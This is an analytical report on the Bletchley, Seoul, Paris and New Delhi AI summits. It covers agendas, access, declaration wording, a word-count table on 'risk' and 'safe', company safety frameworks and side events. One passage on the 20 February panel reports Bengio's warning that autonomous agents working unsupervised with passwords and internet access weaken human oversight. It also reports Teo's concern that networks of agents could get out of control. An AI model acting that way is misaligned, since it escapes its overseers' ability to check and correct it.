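The New Delhi summit set aside different days for different audiences. IndiaAI's tentative outline scheduled keynotes, panels, an exhibition and collections of case studies on subjects such as health and farming for the first two days, and a research symposium and industry sessions for the third. Modi led the formal opening on the fourth day, 19 February, which also included a leaders' plenary and a roundtable for chief executives. Governments were due to adopt the declaration on the fifth day.

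Anyone who wanted heads of government to hear about severe risk therefore needed a place on 19 February. But PMO India announced that chief executives and government leaders would discuss investment, research collaboration, supply chains and the deployment of AI systems. IndiaAI's outline adds "the future of responsible AI", which could include safety. In Seoul, the hosts had given much the same kinds of people a different agenda, and the companies told the leaders what they were doing about safety.

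Speakers in New Delhi talked most about sovereignty, meaning a country's control over the AI it depends on. BOOM's *India's AI Summit Was a Trade Fair Dressed in Sanskrit*, a newsletter by an Indian journalist who was there, reports that the subject came up in every keynote and panel. This is surely an exaggeration for a summit with hundreds of sessions, but it gives an idea of what visitors heard.

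Two stories about well-known speakers suggest that the organisers pushed safety and ethics to the edges of the programme. Both need some qualification.

The first is about Alondra Nelson's panel, which also included the journalist Karen Hao. Alanoca and Okolo report that it was the only panel at the summit made up entirely of women, and that it was held in a far-off room in the last session of the last day. Their article is the only source for these details. The panel is a good example of poor placement, since by that session many visitors would have left and governments would have had little or no time to change the declaration. But it focused on who had access to the summit and who controlled the debate about AI, not on severe risk.

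Nelson also spoke in a much better slot. On 20 February she joined a panel on AI safety with Josephine Teo, the minister who had chaired the Bletchley roundtable on loss of control, and Adam Beaumont, the director of the UK's AI Security Institute. Digital Watch's *AI Safety at the Global Level Insights from Digital Ministers Of* (2026) records this panel. The late panel is therefore evidence of how the organisers treated its subject rather than Nelson herself.

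BOOM reports that Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who leads the International AI Safety Report, spent 45 minutes stuck in traffic because of VIP motorcades, never reached the main stage, and gave his remarks over a blurry video link from the Canadian embassy instead. No other source confirms this. If it is accurate, the motorcades kept him from the stage, and the organisers may well have wanted him to speak there.

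Bengio took part in the official programme. The transcript of the 20 February panel begins with his remarks, and he then answered questions from the moderator. The transcript doesn't show whether he attended in person or by video, so this may be the talk that BOOM described. Either way, he spoke to a minister and the head of an AI safety institute about severe risk. He probably lost the chance to address a larger audience, which may have included heads of government.

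Whether a session can affect the closing text also depends on its timing, and not only in New Delhi. Governments had signed the Bletchley Declaration by the end of the first day, Computer Weekly reported. The roundtables took place the same day, so they can have contributed little to it. Their conclusions went instead into the chair's summary, where the UK government described what participants had debated in the second round of roundtables.

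Bletchley's sessions on severe risk had a prominent place in the programme and a senior audience, but they came too late to shape the declaration. For example, participants at the scientists' roundtable, chaired by the British chief scientific adviser Angela McLean, raised the idea that developers should have to prove their systems safe. It appeared in the chair's summary but not in the declaration.

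In New Delhi the safety panel took place on the day the organisers had set aside for adopting the declaration. The working groups had a better chance of influencing the results because they started months earlier. News On AIR's *India AI Impact Summit provides global platform to shape future-oriented agenda* (2026) announced that they would present "concrete deliverables" at the summit, including trusted AI tools. India also set up expert engagement groups. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance that works on free expression and privacy, reports that it helped two of them shape companies' voluntary commitments on multilingual AI. This claim is plausible, although the alliance is describing its own success.

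*Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits* (Hickok, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) is more critical of the New Delhi summit as a whole. It finds that broader participation did little to connect discussions among academics and civil society with governments' decisions. Two of the four authors run the Global Network Initiative, so they had seen the process from inside and also had an interest in a larger role for groups like theirs.

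### Invitations and dates

The guest list at Bletchley was short, and the organisers kept journalists out of the roundtables. Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, said afterwards that participants had put "tough questions" to the companies, according to Computer Weekly. Of the eight chairs on the first day, three were ministers and one was the government's chief scientific adviser. The other four came from universities, research bodies and non-profit organisations, so people from outside government had some influence if they were invited.

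Access to the summit was limited. Two days before it began, several non-profit organisations and trade unions complained in an open letter to Sunak that he had left out unions, activists and campaigners who could represent the people AI was already affecting most. The law firm Allen & Overy noted that no regulators were present either. Some British regulators took part in a discussion at the AI Fringe, a set of events outside the summit.

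China's exclusion from the leaders' sessions at Bletchley and Seoul matters more for severe risk than for most subjects because, according to Transformer, only the United States and China can develop frontier models. In Seoul, companies described their safety measures to a group of leaders that did not include China's. However, Yi Zeng, a researcher at a Chinese state academy, chaired one of the three Bletchley roundtables on severe risk, which gave him more influence over that discussion than most of the ministers had.

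More people could help prepare the Paris summit, but it was harder to attend. Hickok and colleagues report that the steering committee and working groups included people from outside government, whose influence was mixed, and that access to the main summit was restricted. Spending months in a workstream therefore did not guarantee a group a place when the leaders met.

Anyone could apply to attend in New Delhi, and entry was free. The figure of 250,000 visitors is probably a forecast or a count of registrations. According to Computer Weekly, the Indian government's forecast before the opening was 250,000, and BOOM later gave the same number as registered visitors. On the first day, security checks left many exhibitors stuck outside the halls, and Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, apologised.

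The summit's dates kept some people away. Alanoca and Okolo report that Nelson pointed out the overlap with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan. Officials may have to attend during a holiday, but academics and small organisations can usually choose, so the clash probably affected researchers and campaigners from China and Muslim countries more than their governments. China still signed the closing declaration, but this is not evidence that Chinese specialists attended the week's panels and meetings.

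Open registration also did not cover every part of the summit. Hickok and colleagues report that civil society groups could not attend on 19 February, when Modi spoke and heads of state and senior executives were present. Nelson made the same complaint. Before the summit, Gupta had noted that chief executives had their own roundtable, while labour leaders and human rights defenders had nothing comparable.

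Universities and non-profit organisations do much of the independent work on severe risk. If the ban applied to all of them, the company heads were almost the only people outside government who could raise the subject with leaders that day. Company heads know their own systems best, but they have a commercial interest in how governments respond. Bletchley was far less open, but Sunak's group for the second day included experts as well as companies.

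### Public panels and private conversations

Two people who attended mainly governance and policy sessions in New Delhi wrote that the summit had no formal safety track. They found the panels vague, and nobody in the sessions they attended discussed the concentration of economic power or the possibility of people gradually losing influence to AI systems. Some panellists were much more open about serious risks in private. The two writers, who acknowledged that they were new to policy, suspected that speakers were managing their tone for appearances.

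Their account can be true even though the summit had an official working group on Safe and Trusted AI. The working groups mainly prepared the summit and produced documents, and a visitor would not necessarily have found matching sessions in the timetable. The official website also had no effective way to search or filter the programme. Someone who went to four sessions a day for five days would have seen 20 of the 793 events, or 2.5 per cent, and could easily have missed every session on severe risk.

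The 20 February panel is the clearest exception to their description. The discussion was fairly specific, according to a transcript published by Digital Watch. Bengio described AI agents as systems that can work on a problem for hours or days without supervision, and warned that people would give them passwords and internet access. He argued that more autonomy meant less oversight, and called what researchers were seeing when agents interacted with one another "a bit concerning".

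Teo compared Singapore's position with its role in aviation. The country doesn't build aircraft, but it has to care how others build and maintain them because so many people pass through its airport. She wanted governments to turn safety research into standards and laws, but warned that badly targeted rules would give citizens a false sense of protection. She also worried about attacks on networks of AI agents, which she thought could easily get out of control.

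Teo is the only minister among the speakers Digital Watch lists, although the title suggests a meeting of digital ministers. The transcript does not identify the officials in the audience. The session is good evidence that severe risk was on the official programme and that at least one minister discussed it in public, but much weaker evidence that the other governments heard the discussion.

Mark Brakel, policy director at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on severe risk, had much the same impression as the two attendees. He told BOOM that people had discussed risks such as loss of control "in the corridors with greater urgency than ever", but that these risks did not make it into the official outcome. All three cared about severe risk before they arrived, so they may have sought out people who shared their concerns. Other visitors welcomed the change of subject. *THE TALK*, a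 bulletin from the Indian research and advocacy group CUTS, praised the summit for moving beyond abstract debates about frontier capabilities to practical questions about using AI.

Some of the caution on stage may have come from the format. A minister on a public panel, with cameras running and investors in the audience, has good reasons not to speculate about losing control of AI. The participants in Teo's roundtable at Bletchley could consider a pause in frontier development because journalists were not in the room and the published summary did not attribute remarks to anyone. Outsiders could read the conclusions the same day but couldn't tell which governments had supported them.

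## What reaches the declarations and company commitments

The closing declarations are the best record of what governments were willing to endorse at each summit, because each lists the governments that accepted it, while a chair's summary can report participants' views without naming anyone. The declarations show little about what anyone did afterwards.

### Who writes the text, and when

Host governments draft the declarations and negotiate them with other governments, mostly in private. Papers from the Council of the EU, where the member states meet, show some of the timing, because the member states must approve a declaration before the EU endorses it.

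The Paris statement was complete at least eleven days before the summit. Transformer's *Leaked* published a draft dated 30 January 2025, and the final statement was identical to it, according to Transformer's *The embarrassing failure of the Paris AI Summit*. The American government had contributed to the text while Joe Biden was still president, according to Axios' *Paris AI summit forecast* (2025). EU member states voted unanimously to endorse it in a vote that closed on the evening of 6 February, according to the Council of the EU's *End of Written Procedure* (2025).

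Preparations for New Delhi followed a similar course. In mid-January 2026 the European Commission gave notice that it wanted to join talks on a declaration (Council of the EU, *Commission’s intention to enter into discussions*, 2026). The member states received a revised draft on 10 February (Council of the EU, *AI Impact Summit Declaration*, 2026). The final text, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), differs from this draft only in spelling, grammar, punctuation and the list of endorsers, where the draft still had the placeholders "A", "B" and "C".

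Leaders met on 19 February, nine days after that draft. Most visitors to the summit could not have known what the draft said. TIME reported during the week that few details were available and that Ashwini Vaishnaw, the information technology minister, planned to release the text on the Saturday. By the time leaders met, a speech in New Delhi could hardly have added a sentence on severe risk, so anyone who wanted one had to persuade a negotiating government by early February.

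At Seoul, ministers said their statement was based on their discussion on 22 May, the day they endorsed it. The statement is about 1,770 words long, and 27 governments and the EU could hardly have written it from scratch in a day, so officials had probably settled most of the wording beforehand there too.

### What each text contains on severe risk

Bletchley had the narrowest focus of the summits, but its declaration also covered priorities other than frontier AI. The declaration turns to frontier AI in its fourth paragraph, after three on the benefits of AI, the UN's development goals, and problems such as bias, privacy and deceptive content. Governments called all of these problems "critically important".

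The governments were worried about frontier AI because they thought nobody fully understood its capabilities, which made them hard to predict. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation. They said the companies building the most powerful systems had a "particularly strong responsibility" for safety, including testing. Their own agenda was to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks and to develop national policies to deal with them, with each government free to choose its own approach.

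The Seoul summit produced a short leaders' declaration with an annex, and a longer statement by ministers. The leaders' declaration does not describe any severe risk. Its annex lists practical steps that AI safety institutes might take together, such as sharing information about models, monitoring incidents and creating common tests.

The ten countries and the EU whose leaders endorsed these two texts had also taken part in a session on testing with AI companies at Bletchley, according to the UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The small number of signatures on the Seoul Declaration therefore reflects how few governments were invited, not a collapse in support after Bletchley.

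The ministers' statement is the most specific text from the summits. Besides naming two dangerous capabilities, ministers accepted a role in promoting credible outside evaluations of frontier models that were developed in their own countries and could pose severe risks. They listed what an assessment might consider, including a model's safeguards and foreseeable misuse. They also wanted more data on AI agents, an early concern for May 2024.

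Ministers also planned to work with companies and researchers to identify thresholds, the levels at which a risk would be severe unless someone reduced it. Their "ambition" was to have proposals ready before the Paris summit. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* overstated this commitment in its headline, which said 27 nations and the EU were "to set red lines".

The Paris statement contains no thresholds. In the copy the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, governments set six priorities, including wider access to AI, jobs, sustainability and competition. One priority lists "safe" alongside "open", "inclusive", "transparent" and "ethical". Near the end, governments praised the Bletchley and Seoul summits for advancing cooperation on safety and noted the voluntary commitments made there. The only risk they promised to keep addressing was to "information integrity", roughly the reliability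 of what people read and see.

Many researchers thought this was a serious failure. Transformer reported that the computer scientist Stuart Russell called the omission of catastrophic risks "negligence of an unprecedented magnitude". In *Expert Comment*, an article from Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, however, Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the shift away from AI safety, though they still thought the summit had missed a chance to improve global governance.

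The nearest equivalent in the New Delhi declaration is a two-paragraph section called "Secure and Trusted AI". The working group on the subject was called "Safe and Trusted AI", but the word "safe" was already missing from the declaration's 10 February draft. This may have been a deliberate concession to a government that disliked the word, but confirming this would require earlier drafts.

One sentence in the section closely resembles a sentence from the Bletchley Declaration. In 2023 governments affirmed that deepening their understanding of "these potential risks", and of how to address them, was "especially urgent". In 2026 they noted that deepening their understanding of "the potential security aspects" of AI "remains important". If the Indian drafters started from the Bletchley wording, they or their negotiating partners removed the references to risks and urgency.

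The rest of the section supports industry-led security measures and recognises the Trusted AI Commons, which the working group had planned. The declaration does not mention weapons, cyberattacks or loss of human control.

### Counting "risk" and "safe"

Counting the words that begin with "risk" or "safe" per 1,000 words of body text gives a rough way to compare texts of different lengths. The Bletchley Declaration has 18 words beginning with "risk" in about 1,135 words, or 15.9 per 1,000.

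| Text | Endorsers | Words (approx.) | "risk" (per 1,000) | "safe" (per 1,000) | Both per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | 28 countries, EU | 1,135 | 18 (15.9) | 15 (13.2) | 29.1 |
| Seoul Declaration (leaders) | 10 countries, EU | 680 | 4 (5.9) | 13 (19.1) | 25.0 |
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | 27 countries, EU | 1,770 | 22 (12.4) | 29 (16.4) | 28.8 |
| Paris statement | 58 countries, EU, African Union Commission | 795 | 1 (1.3) | 6 (7.5) | 8.8 |
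| New Delhi declaration | 90 countries, EU, IFAD | 890 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

IFAD is the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency. The totals leave out titles, section headings and lists of countries. They were counted by hand, so another person might get slightly different results. The newspaper columnist Parmy Olson, for example, puts the Paris statement at 799 words.

Anda Bologa, a researcher at the think tank Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA), wrote that the New Delhi declaration does not use the words "risk" or "safety". The count confirms this. The declaration also does not contain "safe", "safeguard" or "risky", and it uses "voluntary" ten times.

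Bologa also described New Delhi as the culmination of a gradual shift that had begun in Seoul. The texts fit this description less well. Seoul's hosts did add new subjects to the agenda, as Bologa pointed out, but the ministers' statement there mentions risk at almost the same rate as the Bletchley Declaration from six months earlier. The rate then falls by more than two thirds in Paris and to zero in New Delhi.

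Word counts have serious limits because some matches have nothing to do with dangerous AI. The 29 matches in the Seoul ministers' statement include "social safety nets", the "safeguarding" of intellectual property, and safety from disasters and accidents. One of the six matches in the Paris statement is the name of the Bletchley summit.

Word counts also miss other words for the same thing. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute but kept its work on severe risk, so a government can drop the word "safety" and keep the policy. The body of the New Delhi declaration has three words beginning with "secur", or 3.4 per 1,000. The sentences containing them are too general to make up for the missing terms, but this is clear only from reading them.

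A high rate can also mislead. The Seoul leaders' declaration has the highest rate for "safe" of all five texts but describes no severe risk. Much of its total comes from phrases such as "safe, innovative and inclusive". The ministers' statement has a lower rate for "safe" but far more substance. Its sections on innovation and inclusivity add words, which lowers the rate without taking anything away from the section on safety. All but one of its 22 matches for "risk" are outside those two sections.

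The verbs in the declarations may be more revealing than the nouns. Governments "resolve" to act in the Bletchley declaration, while in the New Delhi declaration they "take note of" seven initiatives and documents. In UN practice, a government that takes note of something neither approves nor disapproves of it. Leaders at the Seoul summit had already used the same phrase for the companies' safety commitments.

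### Why Britain and the United States refused in Paris

Britain and the United States were the most prominent governments missing from the Paris list. Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye, also Bletchley countries, do not appear on the Canadian copy either. A government can be missing because it refused, was slow to decide or did not take part, and it can join later, as New Zealand did with the Bletchley Declaration.

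Explaining why Britain did not sign, a government spokesperson told the BBC that the government agreed with much of the statement but that the text "didn't provide enough practical clarity on global governance" or deal sufficiently with harder questions about national security (*UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*). In the same article, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, found it hard to pinpoint what the government disagreed with. The prime minister's office also said the text did not reflect British policy on "opportunity and security", according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025).

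Five months later a member of the House of Lords asked about the decision, and the minister Baroness Twycross (2025) replied by letter. She gave the same two reasons, almost word for word, and added that Britain had signed other agreements in Paris, on sustainability and cybersecurity.

The complaint about security has some basis, since the statement never mentions national security. But a government can sign a text it finds too weak and then press for a stronger one, so Britain's reasons explain its disappointment better than its refusal to sign.

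The United States did not explain its refusal, and the Law Gazette suggested that the two countries had refused for opposite reasons. The best available evidence of the American position is a speech that Vice-President JD Vance gave at the summit on 11 February, transcribed in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025). Vance said he had come to discuss AI opportunity, not AI safety, which he noted had been in the title of an earlier summit.

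He then said that American AI would remain the world's standard and that other countries should choose the United States as their partner. He said excessive regulation could kill the industry. He also said AI had to be free of ideological bias and censorship, and should create jobs and make workers more productive. He criticised the EU's rules on online content and data protection, and argued that restricting AI would unfairly help the companies already in the lead.

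Vance's best-known line was that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", as quoted in The Spectator's *Read*. He still wanted international rules, but ones that would encourage companies to build AI, and he invited other governments to follow the American model. He also warned them that cheap technology from authoritarian states would leave them chained to a foreign master, according to DW. After Vance had left, Emmanuel Macron, the French president, replied in his closing speech that he too wanted less red tape but that people would not trust AI without some regulation.

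The speech does not fully explain the refusal, because the Paris statement would not have regulated anyone. *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, cites a more specific explanation from The Times, which reported that the United States had insisted on leaving out existential risk, the environmental effects of AI and the United Nations.

If the report is accurate, the Americans got only one of their three demands. Existential risk is absent from the Paris statement, but governments included a discussion of AI and energy and references to UN General Assembly resolutions and several other UN projects. Even that absence may be unrelated to the American demand, because severe risk was already missing from the draft of 30 January, ten days after Donald Trump took office, and the wording did not change after that.

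In a statement quoted by Euronews (2025), Max Tegmark, the physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, argued that the text did not address security threats and that "this weakness led countries not to sign". This matches the reasons Britain gave, but it does not explain well why the United States refused, since its vice-president had just complained about too much caution.

### Why both signed in New Delhi

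A year later both governments endorsed the New Delhi declaration, as did China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel. The number of endorsers grew after the text was final. The first reports, including Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026), counted 86 countries and two international organisations. A few days later, Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) counted 89 countries and the EU. India's official list has 90 countries and two organisations.

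Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) suggests, based on the American endorsement, that the United States may support voluntary cooperation even though it opposes formal structures for governing AI worldwide. The wording supports this reading, since Indian negotiators produced a text that never refers to the UN, human rights, climate or global governance and twice mentions respect for national sovereignty or national laws. The text does recognise AI's demand for energy, but mainly as a reason to build more efficient systems.

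The British endorsement is harder to explain. The government had refused to sign in Paris because the text lacked clarity on global governance and avoided hard questions about security. The New Delhi declaration has nothing on global governance and less on danger than the Paris statement. If those had been Britain's only reasons in 2025, it should have refused again. The government may have changed its view of what such declarations are for, or it may have cared more about avoiding isolation from the United States than it admitted in Paris. There is no direct evidence for either explanation.

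### Whether weaker wording won more support

In the table, mentions of risk and safety fall from 29 per 1,000 words to none as the number of endorsing countries rises from 28 to 90, which at first sight suggests a trade-off between addressing risk and gaining broad support. Bologa argues that the New Delhi declaration's broad support was "by design", because the declaration consists of guides, principles and shared resources that create no firm expectations about testing, disclosure or liability.

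She may be right about the low bar, but the number of signatures is weak evidence for it, because the hosts' guest lists explain much of the difference between the two summits' totals. The British hosts invited only a small group of countries to Bletchley, and every country there endorsed the declaration. Participants from over 100 countries came to Paris, where 58 countries signed. That was fewer than 60 per cent of the countries represented, even though the Paris text was weaker.

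Of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, 22 appear on the Canadian list of countries that endorsed the Paris text, and all but Nigeria and Türkiye appear on the Indian list for New Delhi. The Bletchley countries that endorsed the later texts had already accepted language about catastrophic harm, so removing it from those texts could not have been necessary to win their support unless their governments had changed their minds.

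The United States had clearly changed its position by the Paris summit. It endorsed the Bletchley Declaration under Biden but would probably have objected to much of it under Trump. The Paris statement had almost no language on severe risk, yet the Americans still refused to sign it. Other passages, perhaps those on the UN and the environment, probably mattered more to them.

More than 60 of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi text had never been asked to endorse the Bletchley one. Some might have refused stronger wording. Others, with no frontier AI companies of their own, might have welcomed a promise that richer countries would test their systems. To find out, researchers would need the drafts that governments rejected, or interviews with the negotiators.

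The New Delhi declaration has wide support but contains little. Critics thought it was too generic to protect the public, according to Khaleej Times' *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026). Ninety governments agreed that AI should be secure and trustworthy, but none of them can cite the declaration to make another government or a company test a model.

### What companies promised in Seoul

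In Seoul, companies made more precise promises than most governments did. Sixteen signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Chinese company Zhipu AI also signed, although the Chinese government endorsed neither of the Seoul texts. Four more companies joined later.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, explaining how it would deal with severe risks from its own models. The framework was supposed to set thresholds at which a risk would become intolerable and describe the tests and safeguards the company would use to stay below them. If a company could not keep a model's risks below its thresholds, it promised not to develop or deploy that model.

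One weakness of the promise is that each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has crossed them. But the promise is easier to check than most summit language, because anyone can see on a given date whether a company has published a document. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, all of them among the twenty signatories.

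Governments had set themselves a similar task with the same deadline, but the Paris statement contained no thresholds. The companies probably did better because each was responsible for its own document, and journalists could ask where it was. Twenty-seven ministers shared responsibility for the thresholds, and the next host was planning a summit on other subjects.

Several companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had published frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the Seoul commitments can't explain all twelve frameworks. They better explain the ones that companies published in the days around the Paris summit.

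Neither of the later declarations strengthened the promise. In Paris, governments noted the earlier voluntary commitments without asking for the missing frameworks, and the New Delhi declaration does not mention the commitments. A law that California passed in 2025 does require the largest frontier developers to publish a framework, but the companies still largely decide what it contains.

### What companies promised in New Delhi

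In New Delhi, companies made two voluntary promises, called the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. The first is to provide evidence on how people use AI, Global Government Forum reported, to help governments make policy on matters such as jobs and skills. The second is about testing AI systems in more languages and cultural settings.

Both promises are reasonable to ask of AI companies, which governments currently have to rely on for data on how AI is used. But a company could keep both and still release a system that exceeded every risk threshold in its Seoul framework, because neither promise requires it to set a limit on dangerous capabilities or hold back a model.

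Work on languages could still help with severe risk. A safeguard that works in English may fail in another language, and the Seoul ministers had already called for testing methods that took linguistic diversity into account. How much the New Delhi promise helps safety depends on what the companies test. If they check only whether a model gives fluent and useful answers in Hindi or Swahili, they will not learn whether it refuses to help with a weapon in those languages.

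Company commitments changed between Seoul and New Delhi in line with the declarations. The Korean and British hosts asked companies what they would do about severe risks, while the Indian hosts asked them to help spread the benefits of AI. The older promises still stand, though they are voluntary, and a host with different priorities has little reason to spend time on them.

### The International AI Safety Report

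The longest-lasting product of Bletchley is probably what is now called the International AI Safety Report. Governments at the summit backed a scientific review of what researchers knew about the capabilities and risks of frontier AI, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio agreed to lead it. The report summarises evidence and does not recommend particular policies, which makes it easier for governments that disagree about regulation to support it.

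An interim version of the International AI Safety Report came out in May 2024, just before the Seoul summit. The first full report followed in January 2025, shortly before Paris, and the second in February 2026, about two weeks before New Delhi. Officials preparing for each summit could therefore consult an up-to-date account of severe risk, whatever the host had put on the programme.

The summit declarations show a steep loss of interest in the International AI Safety Report. In Seoul, ministers welcomed the chance to read the final version before the Paris summit and promised to work together on later ones. The leaders went further in their annex, saying they intended to use such assessments to "guide and align" their policies. The Paris statement does not mention the report, although governments there reaffirmed their commitment to a new UN scientific panel on AI. The New Delhi declaration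 does not mention the report either.

The report's timing makes these omissions less surprising. The leaked Paris draft is dated one day after the full report came out, and negotiators in New Delhi had only a week between the second report and the nearly final draft. Neither group had much time to react to new findings, though both could still have mentioned that the report existed.

Bengio's team could continue without such a mention because it did not depend on each new host. The UK's AI Security Institute provides the secretariat, and the team's researchers also work on the subject between summits. The ministers' plan for thresholds had no permanent staff or named leader.

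## How independent side events are organised

Organisers of an independent side event need a room, some money and guests, but not the host government's permission. Many of the guests are already in town for the summit. Organisers can't make ministers attend or delegates read what they publish, so much of the planning goes into overcoming these two problems.

### Who organises and who pays

Large side events usually have several organisers. The AI Fringe was a week of events in London and other British cities at the time of the Bletchley summit. Its organisers included the communications consultancy Milltown Partners, Google DeepMind, the Alan Turing Institute and the law firm Clifford Chance, according to Clifford Chance's *The UK AI Safety Summit and Fringe* (2023).

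A smaller team can manage a one-day meeting. Three people organised the Paris AI Security Forum in February 2025, with backing from the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, a grantmaker, and FAR.AI, a research group. According to the AI Security Forum, one of them, Nitarshan Rajkumar, had co-founded the UK's AI Safety Institute. His contacts may help explain why the speakers included staff from that institute and from the European Commission's AI Office. The forum's fiscal sponsor is Hack Club, an American charity that handles donations for the forum so the organisers don't have to set up their own charity.

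Organisers tend to name their funders without giving amounts. AI Safety Connect, which runs invitation-only meetings on severe risk, lists four supporters for its 2026 New Delhi programme: the Minderoo Foundation, Sympatico Ventures, the Future of Life Institute and a fund called AISTOF. Minderoo's founder, Andrew Forrest, and Sympatico's founder, Eileen Donahoe, spoke at the event, according to Lokmat Times' *AI Safety Connect convenes 250 global leaders in New Delhi* (2026).

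Donahoe is also a former American envoy for digital freedom, so the organisers might well have invited her anyway. But funders can influence the programme of a side event, as they can at an official summit. The Swiss ministries at least wrote down their draft terms for sponsors, including the panel seat for a "gold" partner. Without similar terms from AI Safety Connect, outsiders can't tell whether donors had any say over its programme.

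### Guests, quotation and timing

Organisers can open an event to the public, as the AI Fringe deliberately did, or choose their guests. The first conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI), in Paris, was free, but people had to submit a statement of interest or a talk proposal to be considered for an invitation, according to Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*. Choosing guests lets organisers introduce officials to particular researchers, but it also makes it easier to fill a room with people who agree with each other.

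Attendance figures for these events need some care because turnout can differ from ticket sales and forecasts. Digital Science's *FuturePub London* reports that one evening event in the AI Fringe programme sold out its first 250 tickets and drew about 180 people. The organisers of the Paris AI Security Forum planned for 150 and later reported around 200. AI Safety Connect forecast about 250 for its New Delhi event, and a news report that evening gave the same figure, so the report may have repeated the forecast.

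Rules on quotation affect what officials are willing to say. AI Security Forum's *Information Sharing Policy* (2024), written for an earlier meeting in the series, set different rules for sessions on the same day. Organisers recorded some sessions for the public, after giving speakers a chance to opt out, and held others under the Chatham House Rule. They announced which rule applied, both aloud and on a slide. Journalists needed permission to quote any attendee.

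A closed session can still produce a public document. At the Athens Roundtable, a yearly meeting that took place in London in December 2025, experts spent several hours privately discussing enforceable limits on AI and preparation for serious incidents. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention Preparedness Athens 2025 Report* (2026) explains that the organisers transcribed the sessions, removed the names and analysed the transcripts. The meeting was not a summit side event, but side events could use the same method. It lets officials read the arguments without anyone having to defend them in public, though readers can't tell whether a point came from a diplomat or a campaigner.

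Organisers also have to decide how long before the summit to hold their event. Delegates are easiest to reach during summit week, but by then negotiators have usually finished the declaration. A meeting several months earlier has a better chance of affecting the text, but fewer of the people organisers want to reach will be in the host city.

Some organisers accept official status to gain access to the host government. In October 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) ran a closed meeting on science, safety and society in New Delhi with two Indian research organisations. India's information technology ministry designated it an official pre-summit event, which gave Indian officials a reason to come, and the government's principal scientific adviser attended.

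The main independent events with known organisers compare as follows:

| Event | Timing | Admission | Reported attendance | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Fringe, London and other British cities | 30 October to 3 November 2023, overlapping with the summit | Public | No total | AI's effects on society, with some sessions on frontier AI |
| IASEAI conference, Paris | 6–7 February 2025, the week before the summit | Invitation after a statement of interest | No total | Safety and ethics |
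| AI Security Forum, Paris | 9 February 2025, the day before the summit | Selected guests | About 200 | Protecting AI systems and preventing their misuse |
| AI Safety Connect Day, New Delhi | 18 February 2026, during the summit | Invitation | About 250 | International cooperation on AI safety |
| AI safety mixer, New Delhi | 17 February 2026, during the summit | Registration | 30 to 40 | Severe risk |

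### London, 2023

The AI Fringe began two days before the Bletchley summit and ended the day after it, with most of its talks at the British Library. Smith (2023) describes it in *AI Fringe* as completely independent of the summit. Each day had a theme, from "AI for everyone" on the Monday to what should happen next on the Friday. Anyone can still watch the recordings.

The Fringe was organised independently but had plenty of contact with the government. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, opened it and called such events "absolutely crucial" for making the voices of wider society heard (*Secretary of State speech to AI fringe*). Matt Clifford, Rishi Sunak's representative for the summit, and Angela McLean, the chief scientific adviser, spoke on the last day. The chief executive of the DRCF, a forum of British digital regulators, joined a panel with officials from all four of its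 members (DRCF, 2023).

The 24 partners listed by the Fringe's organisers included the British Academy, the Alan Turing Institute and techUK, which had each just run an official pre-summit event. These ties to the official programme gave the Fringe a better audience than most campaigners could have attracted alone, but also meant it was never simply a protest against the summit.

Most AI Fringe sessions were about harms that AI was already causing, or might soon cause, to workers, artists, voters and people facing discrimination. One day's theme was what AI safety should mean in practice, and speakers discussed how to manage a broad range of risks. The organisers say in their report that they wanted to broaden the discussion beyond the summit's focus on frontier AI.

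The campaign group Connected by Data organised the most unusual part of the Fringe, the People's Panel on AI. Eleven members of the public from across Britain, who knew little about AI at the start of the week, spent four days going to talks, questioning experts, trying out AI tools and discussing what they had learned with professional facilitators. The Mozilla Foundation, the Ada Lovelace Institute and two Cambridge research programmes supported the panel.

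By Friday the panel had agreed on seven recommendations. One was a global governing body for AI that would include citizens as well as experts and governments. Another was a kind of flight recorder for AI models, which would protect companies' secrets but give investigators access when something went wrong. The organisers acknowledge that the panel's eleven members can't speak for the whole public and did not agree on everything. The recommendations are better evidence of what people conclude after some study than of what the British public already thought.

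The Fringe attracted smaller events. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) lists a People's AI Summit on the Monday and an AI and Society Forum on the Tuesday, where the group ran a workshop on an alternative agenda for Bletchley. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns on threats to human survival, held talks the same day, so someone interested in both severe risk and present harms would have had to choose between the two events.

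Connected by Data also worked with the Trades Union Congress and the Open Rights Group to coordinate the open letter to Sunak about the people missing from Bletchley. They released it on 30 October, the day the Fringe opened. In a passage quoted by UNI Global Union, the letter described the summit as a "closed-door event" that was too concerned with remote existential risks. It argued that the harms of AI were already part of daily life for millions of people.

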